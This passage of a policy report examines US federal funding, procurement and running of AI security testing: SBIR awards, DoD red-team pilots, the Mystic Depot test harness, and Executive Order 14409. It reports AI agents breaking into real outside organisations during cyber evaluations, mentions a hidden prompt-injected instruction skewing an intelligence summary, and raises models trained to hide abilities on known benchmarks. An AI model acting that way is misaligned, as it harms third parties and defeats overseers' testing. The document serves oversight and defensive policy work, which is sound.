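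Searching for awards by company rather than by task would make the field look larger, because it would include firms such as Protopia AI and PureCipher, which were not paid to test AI systems. Protopia AI won $1.25 million to let programmers use language models without exposing the Air Force's code, according to MedPath's *Protopia AI Secures $1.25M Air Force Contract to Advance Privacy-Preserving AI Technology*. PureCipher calls itself a pioneer in AI security, but its award was for secure communications in aerial combat, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *PureCipher Awarded Air Force Direct-to-Phase II SBIR Contract*.

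The known amounts in the table total about $6.9 million, of which the two testing projects received about $1.1 million. The list is incomplete. For example, it has no awards from the 2023 topic on command and control, and those could change the proportions considerably.

Still, defence and monitoring would plausibly attract more of this money for two reasons. SBIR funds product development, whereas red-teaming is often a service that ends in a report on one system. And when firms choose the use themselves, they offer what their other customers buy. EDAptive's topic code has the same form as that of the command-and-control topic, so its topic was probably conventional too. The Air Force apparently described the problem itself in both topics, and the work under both included finding vulnerabilities. Two topics are weak evidence, but they suggest that an agency that wants attack testing may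 have to request it explicitly.

### Announcements and records

Companies have an incentive to make these awards sound important. HiddenLayer (2023), Arize AI and Mobius Logic all announced, in nearly identical passages, that their work would address "the most pressing challenges in the Department of the Air Force". This is evidently standard text for winners, so it is not evidence that the Air Force ranked AI security among its most urgent problems.

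The amounts are more reliable. Sweetspot, a service that compiles federal contract data, lists three Air Force awards to HiddenLayer totalling $3,124,359. HiddenLayer announced amounts for two of them, which add up to $3.05 million. The remaining award would be about $74,000, very close to what Enabled Intelligence received for its Phase I study. HiddenLayer called the 2023 contract its second SBIR award, so the remaining award was probably a Phase I. If so, the Air Force records contain no Phase III award to the company, although purchases through a reseller or another contractor might not appear under its name.

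HiddenLayer (2026) announced its selection for SHIELD, a Missile Defense Agency contract with a ceiling of $151 billion. The ceiling covers everything the agency might order from all the selected firms, and selection only allows a firm to compete for those orders. Sweetspot lists a single Missile Defense Agency award to HiddenLayer, for $500.

Jaxon's $1.54 million award is a Phase III contract, so the money came from outside the SBIR set-aside. That makes it better evidence of demand than another Phase II award would be. But Jaxon (2025) describes the deliverable as a prototype for a Space Force laboratory, where developers will experiment before anything moves into operational use. The contract is therefore not a transition in the sense of an agency buying a product from its regular budget.

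Clouse's Air Force figures show 438 "Phase III transitions" worth $8.1 billion in fiscal year 2025 and a transition rate of 35%. If the count includes contracts like Jaxon's, some of those transitions were for further prototypes. It is also unclear what the 35% is a percentage of. The 438 transitions equal about 42% of the year's 1,049 awards, and most Phase III contracts would follow from awards made in earlier years.

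### The lapse and the 2026 law

The legal authority for the SBIR and STTR programmes expired on 30 September 2025. The House had passed a one-year extension two weeks earlier, but the Senate did not pass it, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Agencies could not make new awards under either programme for more than six months. A firm that had finished a Phase I study in September and expected a Phase II contract by winter had to pay its engineers from other funds or let them go. Phase III contracts do not draw on the set-aside, which may explain how Jaxon could announce one in December.

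President Trump signed a law on 13 April 2026 that extends both programmes to 30 September 2031. Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) notes that agencies may carry unspent programme funds from fiscal year 2026 into 2027, so the lapse delayed some awards but did not necessarily cancel their funding.

The main addition in the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026) is the strategic breakthrough award, a much larger kind of Phase II award. A firm and its affiliates can receive up to $30 million over at most 48 months, either at once or as they reach milestones. The agency has to complete the contract within 90 days of receiving the proposal. The law requires the firm to have at least one earlier Phase II award, although Crowell & Moring says in its summary that a Phase I award is enough.

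Accounts also differ on how much money is available. The Congressional Research Service writes that agencies may use up to 0.5% of their SBIR funds, but the law sets the limit at 0.5% of an agency's whole outside research budget, with the money taken from its SBIR set-aside. For an agency with an outside research budget of $10 billion, the first reading would allow $1.6 million a year, less than one award of the maximum size. The law allows $50 million, nearly 16% of the agency's $320 million for SBIR. Using the full amount would leave noticeably less for ordinary awards.

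The firm must match the award in full with new private investment, new government money from outside Phases I and II, or a mixture. DoD applicants face further conditions:

- At least 20% of the required match must be new DoD money.
- The technology must be ready enough to use and must meet a high-priority need.
- A senior acquisition official must commit to including it in a program objective memorandum, the document in which a military department plans its spending for the next several years.

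For a $30 million award, a firm would thus need at least $6 million from a DoD customer and could raise the other $24 million from investors. HiddenLayer already has the necessary Phase II awards, but the official's commitment would probably be harder to get. A drone maker can ask the office that will buy its drones, but a firm that tests many kinds of AI may find that every office would benefit from its tool and none wants to budget for it. The law's selection criteria also let agencies consider whether private investors have neglected a technology, which could help a firm that develops attacks on military vehicles.

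The law also requires each agency to limit how many proposals a firm can submit per year, per solicitation or per topic, starting with fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The limit must be the same for all firms, and an agency may waive it for no more than 5% of its topics. Senator Joni Ernst complained in the Congressional Record's *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026) that the programmes had favoured "a few large companies over truly small businesses". Critics call firms that depend on repeated awards "SBIR mills".

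The text of the cap covers Phase I and Direct-to-Phase II proposals, but not the ordinary step from Phase I to Phase II. Law firms' summaries describe it more broadly, as covering Phase I and Phase II. Most AI security firms have one main product and would rarely reach a yearly cap. A cap per topic could affect them more, because a single open topic can cover many uses. A firm that wanted to propose its detection tool separately for drones, chatbots and satellite images might have to choose one.

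Agencies must also screen applicants more strictly for foreign ties. They must examine a firm's investors, licensing agreements and cybersecurity, and reject it if it has a security risk that connects it to an entity on any of eight government lists. This precaution is especially reasonable for AI testing firms, since a company that attacks military models learns their weaknesses.

Two smaller changes should make the awards easier to use and follow. The Small Business Administration must arrange training for contracting officers on Phase III awards, including how to make them without competition. Federal award records must distinguish Direct-to-Phase II, breakthrough and Phase III awards, so readers should be able to check a company's announcement without inferring a missing Phase I award from $74,000 left over in a total.

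### Cohorts

When AFWERX reopened for proposals in April 2026, it also changed how it groups them. Under its new cohort model, it puts firms with related technologies together and connects them with acquisition offices, Air Force researchers and private investors around a specific military need. Clouse lists seven priority areas:

- combat collaborative aircraft, which are drones that fly with crewed fighters
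- command, control, communications and battle management
- contested logistics, or moving supplies while an enemy tries to stop them
- defence against drones
- manufacturing and readiness
- small drones
- weapons technology

The list includes neither AI assurance nor AI itself, but several of the areas on it depend heavily on AI, and a firm could present its tool as part of one of them. ResilienX won its Phase I award through an open topic in June 2026 with a proposal about uncrewed aircraft, so open topics were still available after AFWERX introduced the new model.

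The model could help an assurance firm by introducing it to the people who build and buy a particular aircraft. Those people control the access that attack testers need, and might also be the DoD customer that must help fund a breakthrough award. But a cohort has to deliver a working military capability, and a tester who finds faults may delay it. If an integrator chooses which small firms join its project, a monitoring tool that reassures operators is easier to sell than red-teaming.

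Firms that test office chatbots fit these seven areas least well. They would have to apply under an open topic or wait for a conventional topic that names AI security, as the Air Force's 2023 topic did.

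## How agencies buy and run tests of AI systems

An Air Force office that wants to install a chatbot next month needs someone to red-team it now, while a small firm with an AFWERX award may need two years to develop a working product. The office can use its own staff, hire a tester, buy a testing platform, or rely on tests that government specialists run under a voluntary agreement with the model's developer. These options differ in cost, speed and who sees the results.

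| Arrangement | Who attacks the system | Who sees the results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | The agency's employees or service members | The agency, which decides what to tell the vendor | Few agencies have people with the skills |
| Hired tester | A contractor | The contractor and the agency, and others if the contract allows it | The contractor may also sell AI to the agency |
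| Testing platform | The agency's staff, with bought software | The agency, and the supplier too if it hosts the platform | Staff may run only the built-in attacks |
| Voluntary agreement | Government specialists | The specialists and usually the developer, but not necessarily the agency that buys the model | The developer can decline |

*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy fellow's paper published by the Federation of American Scientists, argues that DoD should do more red-teaming itself because its people understand the missions and classified threats better than an outside firm could. It proposes giving this work to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit of the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). But CDAO launched that cell to speed up AI delivery, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the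 military’s healthcare* (2025). In-house testing is therefore not automatically independent, since the cell's testers would be judging products that their own colleagues were trying to deliver quickly.

Hired testers can have conflicts of interest too. Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI models and evaluates them, has worked with DoD on benchmarks since February 2024. According to the same memo, it is also developing AI products for the US military commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. A company in that position should not test its own products or those of its rivals. Ordinary procurement rules cover such conflicts, but an agency that uses an "other transaction" agreement may have to write the restriction into it.

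A platform that runs on an agency's own computers keeps the results under the agency's control, which matters most for classified work. The agency still needs skilled staff to decide which attacks suit the system being tested.

Agencies could also learn more from one another's purchases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that agencies had more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. It urged them to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. Such lessons could include which vendors' terms forbid hostile testing.

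### A crowdsourced test of medical chatbots

In autumn 2024 CDAO sponsored a test of language models for military medicine. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises evaluations of algorithms, ran it with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages DoD's healthcare software. According to the Department of Defense's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025), more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the agency, the armed services and the military's medical university. They tested three popular models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice.

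The participants were volunteers. A DoD spokesperson told DefenseScoop that they were instructed to imitate real situations, such as asking for clinical advice, and to use fictional cases instead of patients' records. The organisers hid the names of the models to prevent bias.

The exercise produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. The spokesperson said these included demographic bias that could affect military healthcare, but gave few other details.

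The 800 findings come to about four per participant, but that doesn't show how often the models failed. They would mean a problem in about one exchange in five if each participant had 20 exchanges with the models, or one in 50 if each had 200. The published total also doesn't show how many findings were duplicates, how many could have harmed a patient, or which model did worst. Hiding the models' names was sensible while the volunteers were working, but a hospital choosing among the three needs to know them.

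DoD called the exercise red-teaming, though much of it may have been closer to a user trial. A doctor can find a serious fault without imitating an adversary, for example by asking an ordinary question and getting worse advice for a woman than for a man. But such questions would reveal little about whether a hidden instruction in a patient's file could change the summary. CDAO had paid bounties in an earlier crowdsourced exercise in spring 2024. Paying for successful attacks gives people a reason to keep trying after the first failure, although it can attract many trivial reports.

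DoD planned to turn the medical findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors. CDAO was also writing a playbook so that other parts of DoD could run similar exercises. The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) quotes a senior health official who expected the findings to shape policy on responsible AI. Neither official account identifies a product that DoD rejected or changed because of the findings.

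The datasets could still be the most useful result. Between 31 October and 11 December 2025, the Defense Health Agency ran a limited release of Clinical AI Agent, which records and analyses conversations. Cases in which earlier models had made mistakes would have been a good starting point for testing it. But the cases come from 2024 models, and a vendor that obtained them could train its product to pass. The agency would need to keep some cases secret and have clinicians add new ones.

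DoD also promised to follow the risk practices in OMB's memorandum M-24-10 if the two medical uses fell under it. OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 three months later. Medical advice would probably count as high-impact under the new rules, so DoD would still have to test a chatbot that gave it, though not necessarily for resistance to attacks.

### Testing capacity inside DoD

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has moved within DoD since the pilot. DoD's leaders wanted an "empowered" office when they planned it in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary but now sits under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who is also DoD's chief technology officer. Some analysts warned that the move could sideline the office's work. Andrew Mapes, its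 acting principal deputy, replied in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office could now move faster and concentrate on delivering AI.

CDAO's largest product is GenAI.mil, a website that gives military, civilian and contract staff access to commercial AI models. By July 2026 it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) describes a 180-day pilot in which CDAO places AI experts in operational units. Their main job is to get AI into use, but they could also tell testers how the units use it.

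DoD can't red-team 100,000 agents one by one, because a team that spent a day on each would need about 400 years, at 250 working days a year. It has to test the models and tools that the agents share, then the individual agents whose permissions make them dangerous. Testing an agent that can send emails outside DoD is more urgent than testing one that rewrites memos.

*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 DoD approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work "after months of security testing". A unit that wants to connect the product to its own files should ask whether the testers attacked the model or only scanned the servers. DoD is also piloting AI agents that do some of the paperwork for authorizations to operate. Edwards quotes Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, as saying that generative AI could do many compliance tasks. Automating this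 work could free security staff to test systems by attacking them, or it could make the paperwork more complete while the evidence in it stays weak.

CDAO's staff for responsible AI has not grown with the platform. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that GAO found the responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. GAO also found that 29 of the 64 efforts in DoD's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, according to a summary of the press coverage in The Vanguard USA's *GAO*. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. A council that coordinates this work across DoD did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

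Other staff and contractors also evaluate models for CDAO, so the vacancies don't show the state of all its testing. They are still a poor sign for work such as the medical pilot, because three people could hardly do all of the division's work well. A budget document reproduced by HigherGov gave the division the job of running the council and co-chairing a NATO group on AI assurance. The programme's objectives for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 also included several pilots of a responsible-AI toolkit and new tools for testing safety and performance.

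Defense Secretary Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, and ended its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge whether their weapons worked in realistic conditions. The Director approves the test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress on the results. The services' own test organisations carry out most of the trials, so the cut affected oversight more than the number of people who can run a test.

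A service can still test an AI-enabled drone, but fewer people can object that the test was too easy. Checking an AI test plan takes particular skills, such as recognising that a classifier has faced only attacks designed for a different model. An office of 46 people that also covers missiles, ships and aircraft may have only a few who can do this. The cut also weakens one of the few bodies that could press a reluctant weapons office to let in a red team such as SABER's.

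### Mystic Depot

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, asked companies for a common way to test AI. They named the effort Mystic Depot. They wanted an evaluation harness and a method for creating benchmarks, which are the tasks and scoring rules. A harness is software that connects to an AI system, gives it tasks, records its behaviour and scores the results.

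Defense News correspondent Peck describes a harness with standard connections, so that the government can plug in any contractor's model. It has to audit AI agents safely, let human experts take part in tests, and run reproducible simulations of a damaged network or other operational stress. It also has to support automated red-teaming, which DIU says includes "the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns".

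That wording would allow a product that only runs a fixed list of prompts, so DIU should require software that adapts its attacks to the tested system's answers. Agencies should also be able to add attacks that suit their own systems.

DIU also wanted to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together, which matters for security because a human may catch a successful attack or make it worse. For example, a hidden instruction could make an assistant leave a missile battery out of an intelligence summary. An analyst who reads the original reports would notice, but one who has learned to trust the assistant may pass the error on. People can also trust a system too little. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes a DARPA programme on AI pilots in which human test pilots often overrode the system too early because its tactics looked strange to them.

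The benchmarks had to work for unclassified, secret and top secret tasks. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, they also had to break a mission into measurable tasks, resist gaming, distinguish between levels of performance, and establish baselines using open models. Open models are a sensible choice for baselines because a tester can keep a copy and run it again years later, whereas a commercial vendor may change its service from one week to the next.

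Telling whether two systems perform differently takes more tests than a buyer might expect. Suppose the harness makes 200 independent attacks on each of two chatbots, and 20 (10%) succeed against one and 28 (14%) against the other. The standard error of the difference is √(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.14 × 0.86/200), or about 3.2 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the four-point gap. A gap of that size would reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors with about 500 attacks on each chatbot. An 80% chance of detecting such a gap would require about 1,000 on each.

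Vendor neutrality is harder to achieve than a standard connection. DIU asked that the system give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". If engineers develop all their attacks on one company's model, the attacks will probably work best against that model, and its rivals will look safer than they are. A fair harness would give every product the same budget for adaptive attacks. Comparing an open model without filters to a commercial service that has them would also be misleading, unless the agency planned to run the open model that way.

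Secrecy makes neutrality harder to check. Vendors who have never seen a top secret benchmark cannot train on it, but they also cannot point out errors in its scoring. DIU could partly solve this by publishing the scoring method and some sample tasks while keeping the real tasks secret.

Companies had until 24 March 2026 to respond. The accounts by Peck and ExecutiveGov date from before that deadline, so they describe what DIU wanted rather than a product it had bought. Any prototype from DIU's commercial solutions opening would still need someone to maintain it and write new attacks. If DoD and the intelligence agencies adopted the same harness, one agency could finally understand another's results.

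### Voluntary agreements with developers

Agencies usually test a model after the developer releases it. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, gets access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, under agreements the companies signed with NIST in 2024. Early access lets CAISI report a weakness while the developer can still fix it easily.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not cover all the leading developers or provide for public transparency about the tests. Confidentiality makes a developer more willing to hand over an unreleased model, but an agency that buys the model six months later may know that CAISI tested it without knowing what CAISI found.

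President Trump created a second route with Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The order was partly a response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws much faster than people can, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking how capable AI models are at cyber operations and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable ones, which it calls "covered frontier models".

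The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA share the main responsibility for this work. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting White House officials, CISA and others. NIST has only a consulting role. The NSA has deep expertise in computer attacks but publishes far less than NIST.

A developer that takes part would first ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the access as coming before public release, which is true but less exact, because the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners. The order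 doesn't set how long partners have the model before its public release.

An earlier draft set the review at 90 days instead of 30. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote in a post quoted by Federal News Network that the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. He also said the framework was for models with a real jump in cyber capabilities, not for every new version. Thirty days is enough for thousands of automated attacks, but skilled testers need time to follow up the results. If they reported a serious weakness on day 20 and the developer took a week to fix it, they would have three days left to attack the new version.

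The benchmarking process also measures something different from most red-teaming. The NSA will measure how much damage a model could help an attacker do to other people's computers. An Army office that buys a document-search assistant needs to know whether an attacker could turn the assistant against the Army. A model may be very good at writing attack software and quite resistant to prompt injection, or the reverse, so the office cannot treat a government review under the order as a security test of its assistant.

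The order forbids reading its provisions as authorising mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but companies may still feel pressure to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden advise clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that decline could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows this may doubt how voluntary its cooperation is.

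An official said that the administration had finished its framework for testing AI models by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the procedure for submitting a model than for the test tasks, since a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to hide its abilities on them.

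In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because companies cannot currently tell whether they qualify.

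Her proposal would provide a competent outside check on the NSA's judgement, and these centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they depend on DoD, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the AI companies than of the agency they were reviewing. Another assessor would also take up some of the 30 days, unless it worked alongside the NSA from the start.

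Funding is also a problem. The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear what resources the technical work would have. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The agencies must also ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust and controllable. The two tasks will compete for the same experts unless DoD hires more.

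Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release on a voluntary basis. Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised than the American framework. A permanent team can compare each new model with the last because it has records of past tests, which a new interagency group does not yet have.

### When a test reaches a real organisation

In 2026, several tests of AI models' hacking abilities affected organisations that had not agreed to take part. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. By September, CBS News had described another Anthropic case as the fourth of its kind.

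Agencies are buying tests like these, though these were not tests of a government chatbot under an agency's contract. Mystic Depot's harness is supposed to evaluate agents and run attacks automatically. A human penetration tester who sees an unfamiliar company's name on a login page will normally stop, but a software agent may treat the page as part of the exercise, and hundreds of copies can make the same mistake before anyone checks the logs.

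An agency's contract with a tester should list the computers, accounts, data and methods that are in scope, and forbid everything else. The list also has to cover the tools that the target system can use. For example, if testers hijack a logistics assistant that can order parts, it might send a real order to a supplier, even though the testers touched only the assistant. To prevent this, the agency could connect the assistant to a dummy ordering system or agree that a person will block every order.

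The network should block any outside connection the agency has not approved, because telling an agent to stay inside the test is not enough. The test should use fake passwords, and somebody who did not build the environment should try to get out of it before the agent starts. Strict isolation makes a test less realistic, because many agents need to look things up or download software, but the testers can copy the necessary pages and software onto a local server. If they need a live connection, a person should watch the traffic and have the authority to shut the test down without first asking the client.

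Liability is the issue a contract is least able to settle. An agency can authorise attacks on its own systems, but not on a third party's server that the AI agent finds. The main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it is unclear how a court would treat a tester whose agent got into that server by mistake. Testers have some reason to worry, because Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally.

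The contract can still divide liability between the agency and the tester. A fair division would make the tester responsible for faults in an environment it built and the agency for faults in one it supplied. The agency usually cannot promise to cover unlimited losses, because federal law restricts commitments to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. A small testing firm may need insurance, and the agency should expect to pay for it through a higher price. If the agency won't pay more, the most careful firms may decline the work, leaving it to firms that have underestimated the risk.

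Disclosure rules should prioritise protecting any outside organisation affected by a test. If a test reaches such an organisation's system, the tester should stop, preserve the logs and tell both the agency and the organisation within a fixed period, perhaps 24 hours. A confidentiality clause that required the agency's approval before any warning could leave the organisation exposed for days.

Findings about the model itself need different treatment. The developer needs enough detail to fix a weakness, but if it receives every successful prompt, it may block those prompts and leave the underlying fault unfixed. The agency can share some examples and keep others for a retest. It should also secure the right to pass the findings to other government users of the same model, because an attack that one office's testers discover on a platform such as GenAI.mil could work against thousands of other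 offices.

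## What public funding does to the market for AI assurance tools

Agencies can hire testers or buy testing software only if somebody sells them, and supporters of small-business awards argue that the awards help bring such sellers into existence. Federal agencies issued about $4.5 billion in new SBIR and STTR awards in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025), and DoD accounted for just over half. Applied to AI assurance, the argument has four premises:

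1. Awards pay for work that private investors would not fund.
2. An award shows investors that a firm is worth backing.
3. The prototype meets a real need in government.
4. An agency then buys the product from its regular budget.

If all four hold, the government gets more testers and better tools than it would otherwise have had. The first and last matter most, because an award changes little if investors would have paid anyway, and a firm has to find other customers or close if no agency buys. The second matters less, since an award could help a firm without impressing any investor.

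The best evidence comes from two studies of SBIR awards, one by the economist Sabrina Howell and a second by Howell and three co-authors. Neither has separate results for AI assurance firms, so applying the findings to this market takes some guesswork.

### Energy firms just above and below the line

If firms that win awards do better afterwards than firms that lose, the award may not be the reason, because officials try to pick the better firms. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) addresses this problem by comparing applicants that only just won with applicants that only just lost. At the Department of Energy, officials rank the applicants in each competition, and a separate office decides how many to fund. If a competition has money for two awards, the second- and third-ranked firms are probably about equally good, but only the second gets an award. The average difference in how such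 firms do later, across many competitions, estimates the effect of the award. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

In an earlier draft of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell (2014) found that a first-stage award of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later raising venture capital from 10% to 19%. More than two-thirds of this effect appeared within two years. The award also increased the chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%.

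Howell's later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), covers over 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. She found that a first award increased a firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250%, its employment by about 19% and its revenue by about 15%. She could not tell whether the new patents came from the research that the award had paid for.

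The larger Phase II awards, of up to $1 million, did much less. Howell found that they roughly doubled cited patents but had no significant effect on jobs, revenue or wages. Each Phase II competition had too few applicants for her to compare only the firms just above and below the cutoff, so she compared all winners with all losers. That method should overstate the awards' benefits, since the winners were probably better firms to begin with.

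The result was weak partly because some of the best firms had left the programme. Howell writes in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, her research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, that almost 40% of Phase I winners never applied for Phase II. A disproportionate number of them had raised venture capital.

### Open and conventional topics at the Air Force

The Department of Energy rarely buys the inventions of the small firms it funds, but DoD might. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studies the Air Force's SBIR awards after it began running open topics alongside conventional ones. The main sample has 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an SBIR award.

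Three evaluators score each application on its technology, its team and its commercial prospects. The Air Force adds up the scores and funds the highest-scoring applicants first, until the money runs out. An evaluator would have had trouble helping a favourite, because applicants often ranked differently on the separate scores.

Leaving out the controls for rank, score and topic, the model is:

*Y* = *β*₁·Award + *β*₂·(Award × Open)

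Here *Y* is an outcome such as a later DoD contract, *β*₁ is the effect of winning a conventional award, and *β*₁ + *β*₂ is the effect of winning an open one. For later DoD contracts outside SBIR, *β*₁ was −8.6 percentage points (statistically indistinguishable from zero) and *β*₂ was 20.0 points. An open award therefore raised a firm's chance of such a contract by 11.4 points.

| Outcome after the award | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
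|---|---|---|
| DoD contract outside SBIR | +11.4 points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital | About +12 points | No significant effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | No gain, possibly a small loss |
| More SBIR awards | No effect | Higher chance, on weak evidence |

The open awards were also cheaper, at about $50,000 for three months' work against $150,000 for nine. At that price, the Air Force would spend roughly $440,000 on Phase I awards for each additional firm that went on to win a DoD contract. That figure excludes the Phase II money that many winners received. Howell and colleagues found no effect from winning a Phase II award itself, although the prospect of one may have made the Phase I award more valuable to investors.

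Open topics attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, which might have explained the difference. The study tested this on 507 firms that had applied to a conventional topic and later applied to an open one. Winning the open award still raised their chance of a DoD contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was no longer statistically significant once the model included the firms' age, size and technology.

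The estimates have wide margins of error, and any later contract counts, whatever its purpose. Aevum, which designs rockets that drones launch, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract two months later. A three-month study is very unlikely to have produced the rocket. If the award helped at all, it was probably by introducing the company to people who needed a launch. One of the paper's four authors worked for the Air Force.

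A similar study of AI security would need many more awards than the nine or so found on public record. In a sample that small, an effect of 11 percentage points would amount to one additional firm.

### Would investors have paid anyway?

Economists have disagreed about this since before Howell's work. Slides published by the National Academies, scientific bodies that advise the US government, summarise a study by Wallsten (2000) that compared 367 SBIR winners with 90 rejected applicants. Wallsten found no measurable effect on employment and concluded that the awards had displaced the firms' own research spending. Howell's comparison of near misses is more convincing, since a firm can win an award because it already has a promising, funded project. But she also thinks that SBIR awards displace private investment among larger firms that win many of them.

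Her energy results suggest when the first premise is likely to hold. The awards helped most when firms were young, when technologies were immature, as with solar and wind power, and when venture capital was scarce. AI security is immature, but investors have been eager to fund it, so an award would probably matter less to a company selling chatbot protection to banks than it did to a wave-power company.

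By September 2023, HiddenLayer had raised about $56 million in venture capital. Its two announced public awards, together worth $3.05 million, equal about 5% of that sum. Most of the venture capital came in a $50 million round announced on 19 September 2023, three days before the date HiddenLayer gives for the start of work under its $1.25 million AFWERX contract. The investors may have known that the contract was coming, and an earlier award of about $74,000 may have helped. But the contract can't reasonably be credited with creating a company that had just raised forty times as much.

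The premise is much stronger for tools that attack military vehicles, because their makers have few private customers to show investors. Public money would therefore probably make more difference if more of it went to attack testing and less to defence and monitoring products.

An award can help the winner without enlarging the market. If a venture fund has already decided to back one AI red-teaming company and chooses the one with an Air Force award, the winner gains at the expense of its closest rival, yet a comparison of the two would count this as a success for the programme. Howell looked for signs that winners of the energy awards harmed losers and found none, but she says her results don't show how the awards affected energy investment as a whole. This kind of displacement is a more serious possibility in a field where a few dozen firms pitch to the same investors.

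### What an award tells an investor

Howell found that among the energy firms that won awards, and among those that lost, the firms officials had ranked higher did not do better later, which suggests that officials were not good at spotting promising companies. Although vendors announce awards as if they were seals of quality, a rational investor would have learned almost nothing about a firm's quality from the decision to fund it. Nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists she interviewed agreed.

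She concludes that the money helped because firms used it to show that their technology worked. Oscilla Power, a wave-energy company, won an award in May 2011 to model and test its generator, and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive said the test results had helped and that the award had no value as a certificate. Santoleri et al., who studied similar grants in the European Union, warn that the effect of the funding is hard to separate from that of the endorsement. According to Howell and colleagues, Santoleri et al. also eventually found that the funding mattered more.

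The Air Force awards may work differently. An open Phase I award pays $50,000 for a report, which is too little to fund much engineering. But the firm spends the three months of the award looking for an Air Force office that might use its product. If it finds one, it can show investors evidence of a large potential customer, though this is not evidence that the product is good.

This kind of signal could be misleading for an AI testing firm, because an office that would welcome its tool may have no money to buy it. An investor should therefore ask which office signed the letter of support and whether it has a budget for testing. An award alone is weak evidence of quality or demand.

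### From a prototype to a purchase

The rise in later DoD contracts is the best evidence for the third premise, that the prototypes meet real needs, but it is indirect because the contracts may have been for something else. Howell and colleagues argue that open topics succeed because firms can offer technologies that DoD did not know it could use. This explanation fits AI security fairly well, since an officer who has never heard of prompt injection will not write a topic asking for a defence against it.

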